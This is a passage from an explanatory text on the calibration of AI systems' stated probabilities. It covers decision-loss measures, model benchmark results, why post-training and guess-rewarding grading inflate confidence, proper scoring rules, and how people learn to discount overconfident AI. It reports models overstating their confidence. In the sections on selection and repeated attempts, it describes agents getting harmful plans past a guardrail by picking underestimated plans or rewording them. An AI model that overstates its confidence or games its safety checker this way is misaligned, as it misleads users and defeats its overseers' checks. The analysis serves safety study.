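3. Do this for every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, however many actions it offers. The CDL is the largest possible rise.

In symbols, let a\*(p) be the best action at probability p, q(p) the observed frequency behind a stated p, and U(a, y) the payoff from action a when the outcome is y. Then

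CDL = maximum over U of the average of [U(a\*(q(p)), y) − U(a\*(p), y)]

The rain forecaster's CDL is 0.20. If a taxi is worth only slightly more than 0.60, its user loses almost 0.20 a day, and no payoffs between 0 and 1 produce a loss larger than 0.20.

Hu and Wu show that the ECE limits the CDL from both sides:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

Suppose the stated probability and the true frequency differ by d. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an action's expected payoff calculated from the stated probability is off by at most d. The action the user chooses can therefore look up to d better than it is, and the best action up to d worse. By choosing the wrong action, the user loses at most 2d in expected payoff. Averaging this over all statements gives the upper bound of twice the ECE.

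The loss from miscalibration can be about twice the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a system gives a probability just under 50% to statements that are true 51% of the time, and a user earns 1 point for each statement they correctly judge true or false. The user always guesses "false" and is right 49% of the time, but guessing "true" would have been right 51% of the time. The ECE is about 0.01, and the user loses an average of 0.02 points per statement.

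The lower bound comes from the user who repeats the system's number and earns 1 − (a − y)². Miscalibration lowers that user's average payoff by the average squared gap between stated probability and frequency, which is at least the square of the average gap. For the 100 statements in the first section, this loss is 0.018, the same amount that miscalibration added to the Brier score.

The CDL is close to its lower bound when the errors are small and spread across the whole scale. Suppose a system uses every whole percentage from 1% to 100% equally often, and each is one point too high. The ECE is again 0.01. If someone uses these percentages to guess "true" or "false", the error can lead to a worse guess only on statements rated 50%, which are one in a hundred. The loss on those is at most 0.02, so the average loss over all statements is at most 0.0002.

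| System | ECE | ECE² | CDL | 2 × ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecaster (40% and 60%) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The 100 statements | 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Just under 50%, really 51% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1% to 100%, each one point too high | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The last two systems have the same ECE, but the worst loss that the first can cause is a hundred times larger.

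### Comparing with the base rate

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, use a less demanding comparison, against a forecaster who always states the base rate (the overall share of true statements). The U-calibration error is the most that any user with bounded payoffs would have gained by following that forecaster instead. If it is zero, no such user does worse by following the predictions than by knowing only the base rate.

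A badly miscalibrated system can meet this standard. In an example from Hu and Wu, half of the statements are rated at 25% and are all false, while the other half are rated at 75% and are all true. Suppose a user gains 4 by acting on a true statement and loses 1 by acting on a false one, so acting is worthwhile above a probability of 20%. This user acts on every statement and gains 1.5 per statement on average, the same as with the 50% base rate. With recalibrated probabilities, the user would skip the false half and gain 2 per statement on average. The U-calibration error is zero because no user does worse than with the base rate, but the CDL is 0.25.

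Someone who knows only the base rate and must either act or not act can choose the better of two policies, always acting or never acting. If a system's U-calibration error is zero, its decision curve therefore never falls below either policy. The underconfident models in Van Calster and Vickers' simulations had this property, and the 25%/75% system is underconfident too. U-calibration is the more relevant measure for the first safety test if users would otherwise have only the base rate. A system with a high CDL can still pass that test, because the high CDL may mean only that the system could be more useful than it is.

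A good Brier score is not enough to pass. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives only 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, when half of all statements are true. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always giving the base rate of 50%. Suppose a user has to bet on every statement. A bet on "true" wins 0.9 if the statement is true and loses 0.1 if it is false. A bet on "false" wins 0.1 if the statement is false and loses 0.9 if it is true. A user who relies on the base rate always bets on "true" and earns an average of 0.40 per statement. A user who follows the forecaster earns 0.30, because a fifth of the statements rated at 0% are true and the user loses 0.9 on each.

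### Estimating the loss from a sample

So far, we have assumed that we know the true frequency behind each stated probability, but an evaluator has to estimate it from a limited number of statements with known outcomes. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, call a measure "actionable" if a low value guarantees good decisions and "testable" if an evaluator can estimate it reliably from a sample. The ECE is actionable, but it isn't testable when the system can state any number between 0 and 1.

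Measures that are easier to estimate can be small even when losses are large. One of them, the distance from calibration, is how far the predictions would have to move, on average, to become calibrated. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who says 50.01% on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Moving every forecast by 0.01 percentage points to 50% would make them calibrated, so the distance is tiny. But the first umbrella user, with a threshold of 50%, would be wrong every day. The ECE does reveal the problem, because it is about 0.50.

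Like the ECE, the CDL can make a calibrated system look badly miscalibrated in a sample where almost every stated probability occurs only once. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that if a calibrated system's probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, its users will seem to have lost at least 1/9 of the payoff range, however large the sample. They conclude that no measure can both put an upper bound on the losses of everyone who trusts the exact numbers and approach zero on samples from a calibrated system.

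Their solution is to have users round each probability to a grid before acting on it. A new measure, the soft-binned CDL, then limits the users' swap regret. An evaluator needs roughly four times as many statements to halve this measure's sampling error, compared with eight times for a binned ECE. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with such a guarantee can do much better.

The rounding matters most at the ends of the scale. If the soft-binned CDL is 0.01, the grid has steps of 1/128, or about 0.8 points, and the guarantee is a swap regret of at most 0.04. A stated 99.9% lies between the grid points 99.2% and 100%. The method rounds to one of them at random, with probability proportional to closeness, so 99.9% becomes 100% about 87% of the time. A user with a threshold of 99.95% would then usually act on these statements, even though the system rated them below the threshold.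 The guarantee applies to this user's average loss, but it is of little use to someone who needs to distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%.

Rossellini and colleagues suggest measuring the total error over ranges of probabilities instead, such as everything above 80%, and taking the largest total. This cutoff calibration error can be tested without rounding. It puts an upper limit on what a user choosing between two actions could gain from any relabelling that keeps the statements in the same order. That is enough if the system ranks statements correctly. When Bairaktari and colleagues reversed the ranking in an experiment, the cutoff error no longer tracked users' losses, while the soft-binned CDL still tracked them moderately well. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, from September 2026, proposes another measure that is meant to be both testable and actionable.

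### Higher stakes, higher losses

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes what people hope to learn from a calibration error: if it is low, they can trust the predictions without worrying about a high loss. How low it has to be depends on the stakes. Hu and Wu restrict payoffs to between 0 and 1 only to make different decisions comparable, and multiplying all the payoffs multiplies the loss by the same amount. If the best and worst outcomes are $1 million apart, an ECE of 0.01 allows an average loss of up to

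2 × 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 per decision

The user who guessed "false" on statements that were true 51% of the time would lose exactly this much if each correct guess paid $1 million. With the system whose errors were spread over the whole scale, the same user would lose at most $200.

The payoff range has to include the worst possible outcome, even if it is rare. If a software agent earns 1 unit from each successful action but could cause a harm of 1,000 units, an ECE of 0.01 allows an average loss of about 20 units per action. To guarantee an average loss below 1 unit, the company would need an ECE below about 0.0005.

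### Rare, severe errors

A system can fail the second safety test, which limits the probability of a severe loss, even when its miscalibration doesn't lower the user's average payoff. For example, the software agent earned 1 unit per action and risked a harm of 20 units. Acting was worthwhile on average as long as the chance of harm was below 5%, so correcting the stated 0.1% to the true 3.1% would not have raised the average payoff. But the true chance was about three times the company's limit.

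The ECE has a further weakness, because it weights each error by how often it occurs. Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated except on one query in a thousand, where it states 99.99% and the statement is false half the time. This adds only

0.001 × (0.9999 − 0.5) ≈ 0.0005

to the ECE. In a million queries, there will be 1,000 such statements. According to the stated probability, we should expect 0.1 of them to be false, but about 500 will be.

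If acting on a true statement earns 1 unit and acting on a false one loses 1,000, the threshold for acting is about 99.9%, so a user who trusts the system acts on all 1,000 statements. The user expects to gain about 0.9 units per statement but actually loses an average of 499.5. Spread over all million queries, this loss is only about 0.5 units per query. If the other queries earn 1 unit each and the user would have earned nothing without the system, the average payoff is still about +0.5, so the system passes the first test even though 500 of the user's actions lose 1,000 units each.

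Evaluators sometimes report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, because an average can hide large errors. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends considering it for risk-averse uses for the same reason. In the example, it would be about 0.5 if the 99.99% statements had a bin to themselves. If they shared a bin with a hundred times as many well-calibrated statements, the gap would shrink to about 0.005. Narrower bins hold fewer cases, though, and *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves the maximum out of its evaluation because a few cases in a nearly empty bin can make it unstable.

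Forecasters of extreme weather face a similar problem, although they usually predict a range of outcomes, such as amounts of rainfall, rather than whether a single statement is true. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) warns that forecasts can appear calibrated overall but be miscalibrated for extreme events. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) proposes correcting only the part of a forecast above a critical level, because the most consequential decisions often depend on that part.

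A low ECE does give some protection, because the share of all queries on which a user acts mistakenly can exceed the share implied by the stated probabilities by at most the ECE. With an ECE of 0.0005, the excess is at most one query in 2,000, which is also the rate in the example. This may be good enough for a user whose limit is one severe loss in 1,000 queries, but not for a user whose limit is one in 100,000.

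If the limit applies to each action taken at 99.99%, the guarantee is much weaker. The average error within a group of statements can be as large as the ECE divided by the group's share of all queries, here 0.0005/0.001, or 50 percentage points. If statements rated at 99.99% make up one query in a thousand, guaranteeing that at least 99.9% of them are true would require an ECE below one in a million. The group's share can also change after testing. If these statements became one query in ten, the ECE would rise from 0.0005 to 0.05 and severe losses would be a hundred times as frequent, even though the system had not changed.

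## Why systems become overconfident

A calibration error as low as 0.01 would be unusual for a current AI system. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured errors between about 0.06 and 0.5 for leading language models, and the same model's error could be small on one test and very large on another.

### How well calibrated are current systems?

Chuan Guo and colleagues described overconfidence in neural networks in 2017. In 2023, OpenAI published charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

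ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. With each answer, the model had to give a probability from 0 to 100 that it was correct. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

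Humanity's Last Exam is much harder. It has 2,500 questions, and its organisers excluded any that a web search could answer. Scale AI calculates each model's calibration error from its stated confidence. It uses the root mean square (RMS), which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than the expected calibration error (ECE) does. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the results as of February 2026.

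The most recent figures on forecasts come from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026). The paper tested models on 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026, such as whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The models could search for material published before that date, and then gave a probability of "yes".

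| Model | Test | How the model gave its confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Standard | ConfidenceBench | Number from 0 to 100 with each answer | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ConfidenceBench | Number from 0 to 100 with each answer | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ConfidenceBench | Number from 0 to 100 with each answer | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | ConfidenceBench | Number from 0 to 100 with each answer | 0.344 |
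| Claude Opus 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | Stated confidence in each answer | 0.46 (RMS) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | Stated confidence in each answer | 0.50 (RMS) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Forecasts | Probability of "yes" after research | 0.058 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Forecasts | Probability of "yes" after research | 0.110 |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of the ConfidenceBench questions correctly, but only 34% of those in Humanity's Last Exam. Its calibration error was 39 points higher on the exam, almost as large as the 42-point drop in accuracy, which suggests that its stated confidence hardly fell on the harder questions. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview follow the same pattern. Part of the difference in calibration error may come from the RMS measure and from mistakes in the exam's answer key. One investigation suggested that around 30% of the answers to its text-only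 chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

GPT-6 Astra's result is better than it looks. The test can't distinguish it from a perfectly calibrated forecaster, which would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance with 287 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins. The test also can't show whether events given a 99.9% probability happen 99.9% of the time, because that would take thousands of forecasts at probabilities that extreme. Despite good calibration, the forecasts were not very informative. The best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a forecaster who always says 50%.

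Forecasting without research gives worse results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 events from the prediction market Kalshi. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15–32% of the time. The paper also reports ECEs of up to 0.395, but these are probably too high. The models were supposed to give the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once, although the correct answer was "no" 60% of the time. It seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used 3,000 questions from another market, Polymarket. On the more recent questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 from always stating the base rate,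 and the newer versions were no better than the older ones.

How someone asks for a probability can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) tested Jev, a model that its developer promotes for its calibrated probabilities. The test used statements whose exact probability follows from the information in the question. Jev was off by 8 points on average when asked for the probability that a statement was true, but by 24 when the same question offered "True" and "False" as options and asked for a probability for each.

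When nobody asks a model for a probability, readers can judge its confidence only by its wording, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest, but doubt was so rare that it separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

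### Grading that rewards guesses

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that followed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a model's high probabilities were all somewhat too high, scaling them down by a common factor would reduce the loss, so training tends to make that correction.

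In the second stage, post-training, developers try to make the model useful. They measure progress mainly with tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. A guess never scores lower than "I don't know", however unlikely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

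"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. By the same calculation as for the action threshold, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is above 90%.

Such grading explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they attach 95% to a guess. That can happen because of how reinforcement learning rewards answers. A developer lets the model produce many answers and adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is correct, a correct answer with "60% confident" gets the same score as one with "99% confident". Training then does nothing to keep the stated number accurate, and other influences can push it up.

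Human preferences can make a system overconfident. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. The training text can also contribute. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do.

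The model may still contain better information than it reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in models' internal activations that tracks whether an answer is correct. This pattern was well calibrated but almost unrelated to the one that determines the stated confidence. Some overconfidence therefore comes from how models report their estimates rather than from a lack of information, and changing what the training rewards might correct it.

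### Scoring rules that make honesty the best answer

A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score has this property. Suppose a forecaster believes that a statement is true with probability q but states p. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the statement is true and p² if it is false, so the forecaster expects a score of

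q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on p. The first is smallest when p = q, so the best policy is to state q.

This isn't true of every plausible score. The table shows the expected results for a forecaster who believes a statement to be 70% likely.

| Stated probability | Points for correctness alone | Average absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
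|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Points for correctness are the same in every row. The average absolute error is lowest for a forecaster who claims certainty, so training a system to minimize it would teach overconfidence. The Brier score and the logarithmic loss are both lowest for a forecaster who states 70%.

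Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this kind of reward. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding its forecasts with one of five proper scoring rules, and tested it on 965 other questions. Its ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier score and to 0.043 with the logarithmic score. Discrimination improved much less, with AUROC rising from 0.725 to 0.751 and 0.741 respectively. A rule that puts most of its weight on probabilities near 50% reduced the ECE only to 0.095. Stating the true belief is optimal under all five rules, but how strongly training pushes a model towards doing so can depend on the rule.

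The choice of scoring rule matters most near 0% and 100%. When the example system with doubled log-odds gives 90% and the true probability is 75%, the error adds 0.0225 to its expected Brier score. When it gives 99.9% and the true probability is 97%, the penalty is only 0.0009. With the logarithmic score, the penalties are 0.092 and 0.076, so it penalizes the extreme error nearly as much as the moderate one. A developer who needs reliable probabilities near 0% or 100% therefore has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. However, Turtel and colleagues cut off all forecasts at 0.1% and 99.9% to keep the numbers manageable, so their model could not learn in training to distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

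Training produced large improvements in other experiments too. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), when a model stated a confidence of 0.7 or more, only 23.6% of its answers were correct before it was trained for calibrated confidence, compared with 78.1% afterward. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3 scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% when estimating from evidence whether a scientific hypothesis was true. Models trained with proper scoring rules beat the constant forecast in every field tested.

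Overconfidence in language models is therefore avoidable. But these training methods need questions with known answers, and stating its true belief is the model's best answer only on average over the questions developers use. LawZero's training objective for its Predictor, discussed in a later section, has to work for statements nobody can check.

### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. The simplest kind is a change in the base rate. Suppose a system is calibrated on statements of which half are true, and it rates a statement at 90%. The starting odds are 1 to 1, so the evidence must have multiplied them by 9. If someone uses the system where only 10% of statements are true, the starting odds are 1 to 9. The same evidence raises them to 1 to 1, so statements the system still rates at 90%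 are true half the time.

The same change makes the system too cautious when it states low probabilities. When it states 10%, the evidence has divided the odds by 9, which now gives odds of 1 to 81, or 1.2%. All of the system's log-odds are too high by 2.2, but their spread is right. The system therefore overestimates probabilities across the whole scale when the base rate falls, and underestimates them when it rises. The base rate fell for the testicular cancer model when Van Calster and Vickers took it from Norway to Indiana, where benign tissue was about half as common.

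Evidence can also become weaker after a system is trained. If a news agency dismisses its fact-checkers, its reports should no longer multiply the odds by 10, but a system trained on the agency's old record will still multiply by 10. Its log-odds will then be too far from zero whichever way the reports point, which is overconfidence in the strict sense. Only new outcomes can reveal the error, because the reports themselves may look the same as before.

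It is still unclear how well models stay calibrated on new subjects. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that models' assessments of their own answers become less reliable on unfamiliar cases, and the results for Humanity's Last Exam are consistent with this. But the models trained on scientific evidence stayed calibrated in new fields, although they became worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones. This is safer than losing calibration, because a system that gives less extreme probabilities when it has less information will seldom lead anyone into a high-stakes mistake. However, about half of the hypotheses in that test were true, so the test may provide little evidence about fields with a different base rate.

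### Choosing the highest-rated option

Even when a system's estimates are too low as often as they are too high, the people who use it can still end up acting mostly on overestimates. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose ten options are equally good, and someone estimates the value of each with an unbiased random error that follows a normal distribution. The option with the highest estimate is the one with the largest positive error, so on average it is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations. With 100 options, the top one is overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average.

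Suppose 100 plans each have a 50% chance of working, and a system estimates their log-odds with a standard error of 1. A typical error turns 50% into 73% or 27%. The highest-rated plan will have estimated log-odds of about 2.5, which corresponds to a 92% chance of success. The system's probabilities are off by about 18 percentage points on average across all 100 plans, but by about 42 points for the highest-rated plan, which is the only one people act on.

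A calibrated system would avoid the problem, because it would rate all 100 plans at 50%. The curse is also weaker when the options really differ, since a high rating is then more likely to reflect a good option. If the true log-odds vary as much as the errors do, the best-rated of 100 plans is overrated by about 1.8 instead of 2.5.

Selection can also make a guardrail's estimates of harm too low. If a software agent generates 100 plans and carries out the one with the lowest estimated harm, it will tend to pick a plan whose harm the guardrail has underestimated. Suppose each plan has a 3% chance of causing harm and the guardrail's errors are as before. The lowest estimate will be around 0.25%, well within a limit of 1%, but the chosen plan still has a 3% chance of causing harm. The better the agent is at searching, the larger this error becomes. An evaluator who tests the guardrail on randomly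 chosen plans will not see it.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model itself selected the questions. In August 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed those that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average stated probability was 62%, so if it had been well calibrated it would have settled about 54, but it settled only 9 (10%).

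| Stated probability | Conjectures | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% | 1 | 0% |

We can't tell how much of this gap comes from selection, because nobody knows how the model would have rated the thousands of conjectures it left out. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof, which would make it overconfident about any conjecture. Asking for problems above 50% then filled the list with cases where it had made that mistake. The ranking still had an AUROC of 0.71, so a mathematician could reasonably use it to choose which conjecture to try first, but not to decide whether trying is worth a month's work.

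### Many attempts and many users

A small error rate also adds up when a system makes many decisions. Suppose a checker wrongly clears 1% of harmful plans, independently each time. If an agent submits 100 harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

To keep the chance of clearing any harmful plan across the whole series below 1%, the checker could wrongly clear only about one harmful plan in 10,000. The mistake is to treat the probability for one plan as the probability for the whole series. This isn't miscalibration, because the 1% error rate may be what the developer stated.

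The calculation assumes that the checker's verdicts on different versions of a plan are independent. If the checker gives every version the same verdict, submitting the plan again achieves nothing. But rewording the plan might change the verdict. Jev gave quite different probabilities when Porcedda put the same question in two formats, and an agent that tries many formulations may eventually find one to which the checker gives too low a probability.

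When many people use one system, it is a mistake to assume that their failures are independent. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a separate diagnostic system that fails independently on one day in 100. On average, one hospital has a failure each day, and ten almost never fail on the same day. If the hospitals instead share one system with the same failure rate, all 100 fail together on one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same, so the first safety test gives the same result for both arrangements. The second test gives very different results if the health service can cope with three failures at once but not with a hundred.

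Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. With that correlation, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

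Spiro calls the models "a single oracle with noise", which goes further than the 0.77 correlation between their errors supports. Two forecasters who both say about 50% will each be about 50 points too high when an event doesn't happen and about 50 points too low when it does, so their errors will correlate almost perfectly even if they have never shared information. Some of the correlation therefore reflects only that the events were hard to predict.

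Other evidence does point to common causes. Li and colleagues found that the correlation between models' squared errors was 0.42 for events up to the end of 2024. It was 0.62 for events from mid-2025 on, which the models could have learned less about in training. Wang and colleagues traced some shared errors to the public record. For example, all the published box-office forecasts for one film were too high, and models that searched for evidence found those forecasts and repeated the mistake.

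A user can produce an overconfident probability by combining three calibrated ones. Suppose three models each rate a statement at 91%, and all three rely on the same article. A user who treats the ratings as separate confirmations counts that article three times, just as the forecaster in the first section counted a news agency's report again each time a newspaper reprinted it.

### Predictions that affect their outcomes

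A prediction about people can change what they do, and researchers call such predictions performative. Suppose a system publishes the probability that a certain kind of bank will fail within a year. If the probability is above 50%, customers withdraw their money and 95% of these banks fail. If it is lower, customers stay calm and only 5% fail.

A system that always predicts a 95% chance of failure is then perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always predicts 5%. Calibration gives no reason to prefer either, although publishing the 95% predictions causes most of the banks to fail. If 5% of the banks would have failed without any published prediction, the system that predicts 95% does not pass the first safety test, even though its ECE is zero.

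In other cases, no stated probability can match the outcomes, because people act on it and change them. Suppose that 20% of a group of patients would have a heart attack without treatment, that treatment halves the risk, and that doctors treat everyone whose stated risk is at least 15%. If the stated risk is 20%, the doctors treat these patients and only 10% have a heart attack, so the system appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If its developers then lower the stated risk to 10% to fit the observed outcomes, the doctors stop the treatment and 20% of the patients have heart attacks, so the correction makes the system worse.

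The solution is to define the statement more carefully, as "this patient will have a heart attack if untreated". The original 20% was correct for that statement. But nobody can observe whether patients who receive treatment would have had a heart attack without it.

Any system that prevents the events it predicts has trouble learning whether its predictions were right. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, and a company doesn't learn whether the commands its guardrail blocked would have caused harm. If the guardrail blocks every command with a stated risk above 1%, its record contains outcomes only for commands rated at 1% or lower. That record will eventually reveal harmful commands whose risk was underrated, but not harmless commands that were blocked because their risk was overrated. If commands rated at 10% would cause harm only 0.5% of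 the time, the company could keep blocking them for years without finding out, unless it let some run, for instance in an isolated copy of its systems.

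## How people act on the probabilities they are shown

The calculations have assumed that users take a stated probability at face value. But someone who has seen a system be wrong several times after stating 99% may start treating its 99% as 90%, which would correct for some of its overconfidence without any help from the developer. Other users may ignore the number, or become as overconfident as the system. Experiments have found all of these responses, and how people respond depends a lot on whether they soon find out if the system was right.

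### Learning to discount an overconfident AI

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can correct for a system's miscalibration. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw a one-second animation of dots in two colours, then an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. Both colours had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue to whether the answer was right. Participants judged whether it was, then found out whether they had judged correctly.

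The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. In the last ten, they also accepted 92% of its right answers, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of everything.

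Li and Steyvers explain the learning with the same kind of straight line on the log-odds scale that statisticians use to measure miscalibration:

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. The probability they assign to the AI being right is v, and g is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. After each trial, b changes by α(g − v), and w changes by α′(g − v) times the log-odds of the stated confidence. The learning rates α and α′ can differ between right and wrong answers.

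On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they took a stated 70% to mean 77%. If an answer given at 70% turns out to be wrong, the error g − v is −0.77. With the overconfident AI, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so b falls to 0.25 and w to 0.66. The person then takes a stated 70% to mean 69%.

By the last trial with this AI, the average b had fallen to −1.9 and the average w had risen to about 2.8. The table compares the beliefs implied by these averages with the actual accuracy, calculated from the distributions Li and Steyvers used to generate the AI's confidence.

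| Stated confidence | Believed accuracy at the start | Believed accuracy after 50 trials | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | under 1% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

People moved in the right direction at every confidence level but still trusted the 70% answers too much. The last column shows that this AI was overconfident in a different way from the example system with doubled log-odds. Its average confidence was about 69%, well above its 50% accuracy, but its answers at 90% were almost always right. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Participants therefore had to learn to reject answers below about 75%, but they didn't have to learn to discount very confident answers, as they would with the example system, where answers at 99% are right 91% of the time.

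People take much longer to learn whether extreme probabilities are accurate. When the example system gives a probability of 99.9%, it is right about 97% of the time. Someone who checks 50 such statements has a 21% chance of finding no errors, in which case they would have no reason to doubt the number.

When the AI was more confident in its wrong answers, 44% of participants failed to adapt, meaning they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers correctly. In each of the other conditions, fewer than 15% failed. The people who failed ended with w close to zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to reverse it. Unlike ordinary miscalibration, this condition also reverses the ranking of the answers. A system might reverse the ranking on one subject but not on others, and its users would then have to learn where the reversal applies.

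### Overconfidence without feedback

People do much worse when they aren't told whether the system was right. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, participants judged 30 more, all without feedback.

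Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The overconfident group as a whole followed wrong advice from the AI more often than the calibrated group did (41% against 28%). The advice raised the overconfident group's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 in the calibrated group.

The overconfident AI still helped, so this use was safe on average by the first safety test, which compares decisions made with the system to those made without it. But every mistake in the experiment counted equally, so the action threshold was effectively 50%, where many overconfident systems do little harm. If following wrong advice had been several times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the increase in how often people followed wrong advice, from 28% to 41%, could have outweighed the gain in accuracy.

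Li and colleagues then repeated the photo experiment with another 126 people, but told them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during the ten practice photographs. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the overconfidence, and people followed its wrong advice less often (32%). But they also rejected more of its correct advice, and the measure of wrongful rejection rose from 73% to 80%. The AI raised accuracy by 8.0 points, which was not significantly different from the 7.2 points without the warning.

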